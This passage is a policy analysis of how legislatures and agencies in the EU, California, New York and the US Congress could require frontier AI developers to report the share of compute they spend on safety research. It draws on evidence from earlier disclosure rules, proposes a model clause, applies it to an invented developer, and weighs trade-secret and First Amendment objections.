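The closest safety precedent is a 2010 US law that required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared those mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file, before and after the law. They found that the rule reduced safety citations by 11%, injuries by 13% and labor productivity by about 0.9%. The same records were already public elsewhere, so the change seems to have come from putting them in front of investors and executives.

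Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a rule from the late 1990s that made US water suppliers report on water quality to their customers. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. Using records from 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003, they estimated that the rule cut violations by the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%. Customers drink the water, so they care more about a violation than most chatbot users would care about a safety share.

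Pay disclosure is a better comparison for inputs. A 2006 Danish law required companies with at least 35 employees to give staff pay statistics broken down by sex. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues compared companies just above that size with slightly smaller ones. The gap between men's and women's pay shrank by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier size. This was mainly because men's pay grew more slowly, not because women's pay grew faster.

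An AI developer could raise safety's share of the compute it uses without doing more safety research, by running fewer other experiments and leaving those chips idle. People who want to slow AI development might call that a success, but it wouldn't help a regulator who wanted more safety research.

Two studies looked at rules that set a minimum share of spending, and both found side effects:

- **Health insurance.** Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care and quality improvement, depending on the market, or refund the difference. Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found that insurers below the minimum reached it by paying out more in claims. Claims rose by 7% in the market for individuals and 2% in the market for groups, and premiums didn't fall.
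- **Corporate giving in India.** A 2013 law told large Indian companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes or explain why they hadn't. Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared companies above and below the law's size thresholds. Companies that had been spending less than 2% gave more, but large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut back.

These results suggest that a disclosure rule would increase safety compute only modestly. If it raised the invented developer's safety compute by 13%, the size of the drop in mine injuries, the developer's safety share would rise from 5% to about 5.7%. That is a meaningful gain of 45 million chip-hours a year, but the share would still be far below a third. Researchers also could not repeat these studies on frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them to provide a comparable group without the rule.

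### What a target could displace

The Indian and insurance results suggest that requiring a minimum share of compute for AI safety could backfire. A developer that had been using 8% of its compute for safety might drop to a legal minimum of 5%. A developer below the minimum could reach it by repeating the same safety tests and learning little from them. Researchers might also choose projects that need a lot of compute over better projects that need little.

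Readers may treat a disclosed share as a target even if the rule doesn't set one. If journalists compared every company with Anthropic's 6%, a company at 7% might see no reason to do more. Publishing other measures alongside the share would reduce this risk. Chan and colleagues recommend using their measures in combination because none is reliable alone. For example, a developer that repeated tests to use up chips would raise its safety share of compute without changing the number of researchers working on safety.

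Fist and colleagues want policies that cost little if the risks prove unlikely and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Disclosure meets both criteria better than a minimum safety share would. Most of the cost of disclosure is in sorting the logs, and the hypothetical developer would spend far less on that than the $2.3 billion a year needed to raise its safety spending to a third of its development compute.

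### Compute figures and rivals

The strongest practical objection is that disclosure could help competitors. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. Rivals could also infer product plans from a detailed breakdown. If the invented developer had to report pre-training separately every two weeks, a rival would see nearly a third of its chips move to the final run and could guess that a new model was coming within months.

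Competitors would learn much less from a single safety share, especially if the company publishes it once a year and several months late. If a company moved chips from experiments to a final training run, even Larsen and Dean's fortnightly report would barely change, because both uses count as capabilities R&D. Competitors can also learn a lot from other sources. Applying Anthropic's 6% to the research and internal-use costs in its prospectus suggests that it spent about $360 million on safety compute in half a year, but reveals little about its next product.

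On December 4, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish chose to reveal that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its rivals. But he also believes that the company trains models more efficiently than others do, so the disclosure advertises a strength. A company with a low safety share would get no such benefit from disclosing it, so his choice is only limited evidence that a mandatory figure would be harmless.

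### A regulator or the public

Confidential reporting avoids most of the competitive harm and allows more detail. A regulator could see job logs, refused requests and the compute of unreleased models, and ask questions when a figure looked odd. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up such reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Lifland prefers publication but considers it less important than the audit, because audited records would let a company prove how much of its compute goes to AI R&D.

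But a confidential figure can't influence recruits or customers, and a regulator may not act on it, since no US law sets a standard that a low figure would violate. Industry averages would also hide the companies that matter most. If four developers used 8% for safety and a fifth used 1%, the average would be 6.6%, and the public couldn't tell that one was far behind.

The mine study favors publication, since the regulator's records had more effect when they also appeared in companies' financial reports. The Danish law is a middle case, because companies had to inform only their own employees and the pay gap still shrank. AI developers could likewise show their safety share to all their staff, who would be well placed to notice a false figure.

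Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, supports state transparency laws but concludes that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need to play a larger role. A company required to disclose its safety share could still publish a low one every year and accept the criticism.

The evidence best supports a rule with two parts. Developers would give a regulator or auditor the detailed breakdown every quarter, and once a year they would publish the share of their research compute that goes to safety, using a common definition and including an estimate of error. The delay before publication would protect most product plans, and a yearly figure would be harder to inflate by choosing a favorable week to measure. A legal minimum would be premature because nobody can yet show that any particular percentage is enough, and a minimum can easily become the usual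 amount, as it did for the Indian companies.

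## Amendments that would reach internal allocation

In the EU and New York, an agency could, without a new statute, go part of the way toward requiring a confidential quarterly breakdown of compute use and one published figure a year. This table gives the smallest change that would make developers report something about how they divide their compute.

| Regime | Smallest change | Who could make it | What it would still miss |
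|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Chip-hours of the evaluation teams in the Model Report | AI Office, through guidance | Research on future models; providers outside the Code |
| California | Agents' chip-hours by purpose in the internal-use summary | Legislature and governor | Most experiments |
| New York | Total and safety chip-hours in the disclosure statement | State AI office, by regulation | Changes between filings, which can be two years apart |
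| US cluster survey | A question about what each cluster is used for | Commerce Department, if its survey power is in force | Compute outside large clusters |
| FRONTIER bill | A duty to file the spending total, split by purpose | Congress | Developers below the bill's spending and revenue tests |

Only New York's change and the federal ones would produce a safety share, and none of the five would publish one.

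### The EU

The Code of Practice requires signatories to describe the resources of their evaluation teams in the Model Report. The AI Office could publish guidance that this description should include chip-hours. Guidance doesn't change the Code, so a signatory could refuse, but it would then have to defend a vaguer description. The invented developer would report about 32 million chip-hours a year, only a tenth of its safety research compute.

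The AI Office could also ask signatories to accept a new line in the documentation form. This change would cover general-purpose models without systemic risk too, but a company that objected could withdraw from the Code.

Article 53(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend Annex XI by delegated act "in light of evolving technological developments", and the amendment would bind every provider, including Meta. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU would have three months to object, and either could extend this by another three. But the EU treaties let a delegated act change only non-essential parts of a law, and Annex XI concerns the documentation of a model. The Commission could add an item on the compute used to test the model, because Article 53 already requires providers to document testing. Requiring a company to report everything it does with its chips would probably exceed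 the Commission's power, and a provider could ask the EU courts to annul the requirement.

A company-wide breakdown would therefore require amending the Act itself, which the Commission would have to propose and the Parliament and Council adopt. The July 2026 amendments took about eight months, but they postponed some duties, as many companies wanted. A new duty would probably take longer.

### California and New York

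Section 22757.12(d) of SB 53 creates the internal-use summary. The legislature could amend it to require each summary to give the chip-hours that internal agents used, broken down by purpose. The requirement would have to apply even in quarters when the developer has made no risk assessment. A bill passed by an ordinary majority in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028.

Legislators may be able to build on an existing proposal, because the governor's expert panel recommended disclosure of the compute used to automate AI development. Adding "by purpose" to a bill that carried out this recommendation would be a small change. The hypothetical developer would then report about 0.69 billion chip-hours for its agents, including 0.14 billion for safety projects. Its 2.8 billion chip-hours of experiments would be included only if the bill counted experiments that agents start.

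The Department of Technology's first yearly advice, due by January 1, 2027, is a weaker route because it concerns which companies the law covers, not what they report. But the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets the law's definition, so it could reasonably recommend that developers file the training compute of their largest model. This would help the state apply the law but would reveal nothing about safety research.

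New York's AI office could act without the legislature. To add a compute figure to the disclosure statement, it would publish a proposed rule in the State Register and take comments for at least 60 days. A developer could challenge the final rule in state court. A cautious office would start with agent and monitoring hours in the quarterly internal-use summaries, where its legal authority is stronger.

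### What the FRONTIER bill requires

The federal FRONTIER bill has three levels of duties, and the largest companies would have to meet all of them. Under the U.S. House text, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each model it deploys and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened.

Large frontier developers would also publish a safety framework, register every year and send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Unlike the state laws, the bill requires an official to review each summary. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer follows its framework. The auditor could have access to any records and staff reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit report.

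Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by Commerce. While the auditor checks whether a company keeps its own commitments, the verifier would judge whether those commitments are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend fixes, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about them. For example, a verifier could conclude from job logs that the monitoring team had too few chips and recommend more.

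The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the invented developer refused to file its internal-use summaries for a year, it could owe $365 million, about half of what it spends on compute for safety research. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

None of these documents has to break down compute or spending by purpose. The bill assigns developers to tiers based on their total spending but doesn't require them to report that total. An amendment would therefore have to require both the total and a breakdown.

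An amendment that splits the bill's total for development spending needs a separate heading for safety research. The bill's definition of that spending mentions security and evaluation alongside training. If the total were split along those lines, the invented developer would report $64 million for evaluations, or $176 million with the monitoring of agents, and the rest of its $0.7 billion in safety research would be counted as "development".

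Congress might not have to write the breakdown into the bill. Very large developers would have to file a report after each verification, and the bill lets the new Under Secretary for AI Security require "additional information" in those reports by regulation. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Either power could support a rule on compute. The reporting power fits better because the reports go to the government, while the frameworks are public.

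### The survey and other federal bills

Reviving the cluster survey would take less drafting. The Commerce Department could send owners of large clusters the questions it planned under Biden's order and add one on how many chip-hours went to each purpose. The department would need a working survey power under the Defense Production Act and an administration that wanted the information. Cloud companies often couldn't answer for their customers, so the department would have to ask whoever ran the jobs.

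Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes another bill, H.R. 9183, which would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. Each of the invented developer's three large data centers would draw about 350 megawatts, so all three would have to report, but the reports would not cover how the chips were used.

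The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency information about a model's training and safety tests before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The number of chip-hours used for testing would fit that requirement. Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

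### The FRONTIER bill's progress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors then split up the draft and introduced its frontier safety rules on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two committees.

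In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). No hearing appears to have taken place by early December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

Trahan is rewriting it, and the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her November 19 outline would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules,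 Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

The self-improvement requirements look like the best place to add an allocation report, since a company can't say how much its agents contribute to building the next model without counting their work. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear whether the text covers compute.

Its chances of becoming law are hard to judge. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

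### Federal preemption of state amendments

Federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Section 9 of the introduced bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI systems, and set rules for their own purchases.

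An allocation report would probably fall under the first area, which includes disclosures about a developer's practices for managing catastrophic risk. California could argue that its report concerned the economy or competition. But the state would also want to tell a court that the report helps prevent catastrophes, because that's the strongest justification for demanding it, and making that argument would strengthen the case that section 9 applies.

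The bar in Section 9 has no end date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a panelist at a December 1 debate still criticized a three-year limit, but that limit comes from the June draft. The bar also has no delayed start, although developers would get a year to publish their federal frameworks. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

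Trahan's outline would replace the bar on state laws with a federal minimum, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). A state requirement to report allocation would then easily survive if federal law had no equivalent. If Congress adopted a weaker requirement, such as reporting a yearly total, a court might have to decide whether California's quarterly breakdown was more protective or just different.

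States also face federal pressure even without a federal statute. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Amending SB 53 would be less exposed to this pressure than passing a first law in a new state, since the companies already comply with SB 53, but it would reopen a compromise they accepted.

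### A model clause

The following clause would work in California, New York or the FRONTIER bill with small changes. It applies to large frontier developers.

1. **Compute.** Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, the developer must send the agency the chip-hours it used, on owned and rented chips, for each of these purposes: capabilities research, safety research, research that helps both about equally, serving customers, and filters against misuse. It must also report idle chip-hours. Training a model for release counts as capabilities research.
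2. **Agents.** The developer must report the hours its AI agents worked for each purpose. The compute that runs the agents, and any experiments they start, belong in the totals under point 1.
3. **Method.** The developer must explain how it sorted the work and estimate the error. If it changes its method, it must recalculate the previous four quarters.
4. **Records.** The developer must label each job when the job starts, and keep the labels and logs for five years.
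5. **Confidentiality.** The agency must keep the filing confidential. Once a year, the developer must publish safety research as a share of all research compute, at least six months after the year ends.
6. **Audit.** An independent auditor with access to the logs must check a random sample of jobs each year. The developer must correct the published share if the auditor's figure differs from it by more than a fifth.

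Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER bill would begin too late without records made when jobs run. A company that labeled its jobs at the end of the year would already know what share it wanted to report and could choose labels to match.

The audit provision would need the most adapting. California has no audit requirement and New York dropped its own, so the clause would have to create one in both states. The FRONTIER bill already requires a yearly audit, which Congress could extend to the allocation report. Illinois will require audits from 2028, a year after its law takes effect.

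### The clause applied to the invented developer

The table shows the totals from the developer's four quarterly filings. A fifth of its agents' compute goes to safety projects, and two fifths of its safety research helps capabilities as much as safety.

| Purpose | Chip-hours | Share of all compute | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 4.03 billion | 58% | 100 million |
| Safety research | 0.35 billion | 5% | 50 million |
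| Research that helps both | 0.14 billion | 2% | none |
| Serving customers | 2.19 billion | 31.5% | none |
| Misuse filters | 0.24 billion | 3.5% | none |
| Idle | 0 | 0% | none |

Research takes 4.51 billion chip-hours in total, so the developer would publish a safety share of 7.7%. Safety accounts for a third of agent-hours, but most of those go to short checks that need little compute.

If the developer moved all its safety teams' chips to experiments, the published share would fall from 7.7% to 3.1%, the share its safety agents use. The cluster reports, the research line in its accounts and the FRONTIER bill's spending total would stay the same.

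The audit would be manageable because it only has to catch large errors. A fifth of 7.7% is about 1.5 points. Suppose the auditor samples 400 safety jobs and 700 capabilities jobs and finds the same error rates as in the earlier audit example, 12% and 1%:

corrected share = 7.7% × 0.88 + 89% × 0.01 = 7.7%

The two errors cancel out, and the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the developer would not have to correct anything. At half an hour per job, the check would take about 550 hours.

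The clause would still leave some of the developer's choices undisclosed. The 0.14 billion chip-hours the developer used to train the released model to behave safely would not count as safety research, because point 1 counts the whole run as capabilities research. This is crude, but letting companies split their largest runs between categories would encourage the relabeling that benefits them most. The clause also would not show whether the safety research was any good.

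### Trade secrets

Developers would most likely object that their compute use is a trade secret. That objection supports confidential filing, and agencies already hold a lot of secret business data. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of its test data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could amount to taking the company's property if the law had promised secrecy when the company submitted the data, but that the company generally had no claim without such a promise.

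The published share is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public. But an ingredient list lets a rival copy the product, while a single percentage that is at least six months old doesn't show anyone how to train a model.

The FRONTIER bill exempts verification reports, but not internal-use summaries, from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. Officials would have to limit access to the summaries and could invoke the act's general exemption for trade secrets. If Congress added an allocation report to the summaries, it should explicitly protect the report's confidentiality by extending the bill's exemption to it.

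### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things as well as its power to silence them. Courts are lenient about laws that require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, but much stricter when a law makes a company take a position on a disputed subject.

A California law required social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on contested questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

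An AI developer could make the same argument about the model clause. "Safety" and "capabilities" are contested categories too, and a company might object to publishing a number that makes it appear to care little about safety. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted a similar objection to a reporting rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa. It ruled that companies did not have to describe their products as not found to be "conflict free", but left the rest of the rule in place.

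The best reply is that a count of chip-hours is a fact about a company's operations, like the payroll and injury figures that businesses routinely report. The clause also lets the developer explain its own method and keeps the detailed categories out of public view. Confidentiality isn't a complete defense, since in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists even though the state had promised to keep them private. But the Court based that decision on donors' freedom of association, which reporting chip-hours doesn't involve.

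xAI's suit over California's training-data law, AB 2013, is a closer test. The law makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train generative models. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The case does not appear to have produced a final ruling by December 2026. If xAI eventually loses, a yearly safety share should be easier to defend. If it wins on compelled speech, states could drop the published figure and keep the confidential filing.

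### Limits on delegated powers

An agency can't require developers to report how they allocate compute unless a legislature has authorized it to. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a judge would decide independently whether the "additional information" in the FRONTIER bill includes compute. The phrase is broad, but it appears in a section about catastrophic risk, so a rule limited to compute used for evaluations, monitoring and safety research would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that also covered compute used to serve customers.

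A legislature can avoid most of this litigation by writing the categories into the statute and leaving only the measurement rules to the agency, but the categories are then harder to update as AI development changes. The statute should therefore specify only total compute, safety research, and the duty to explain the method.
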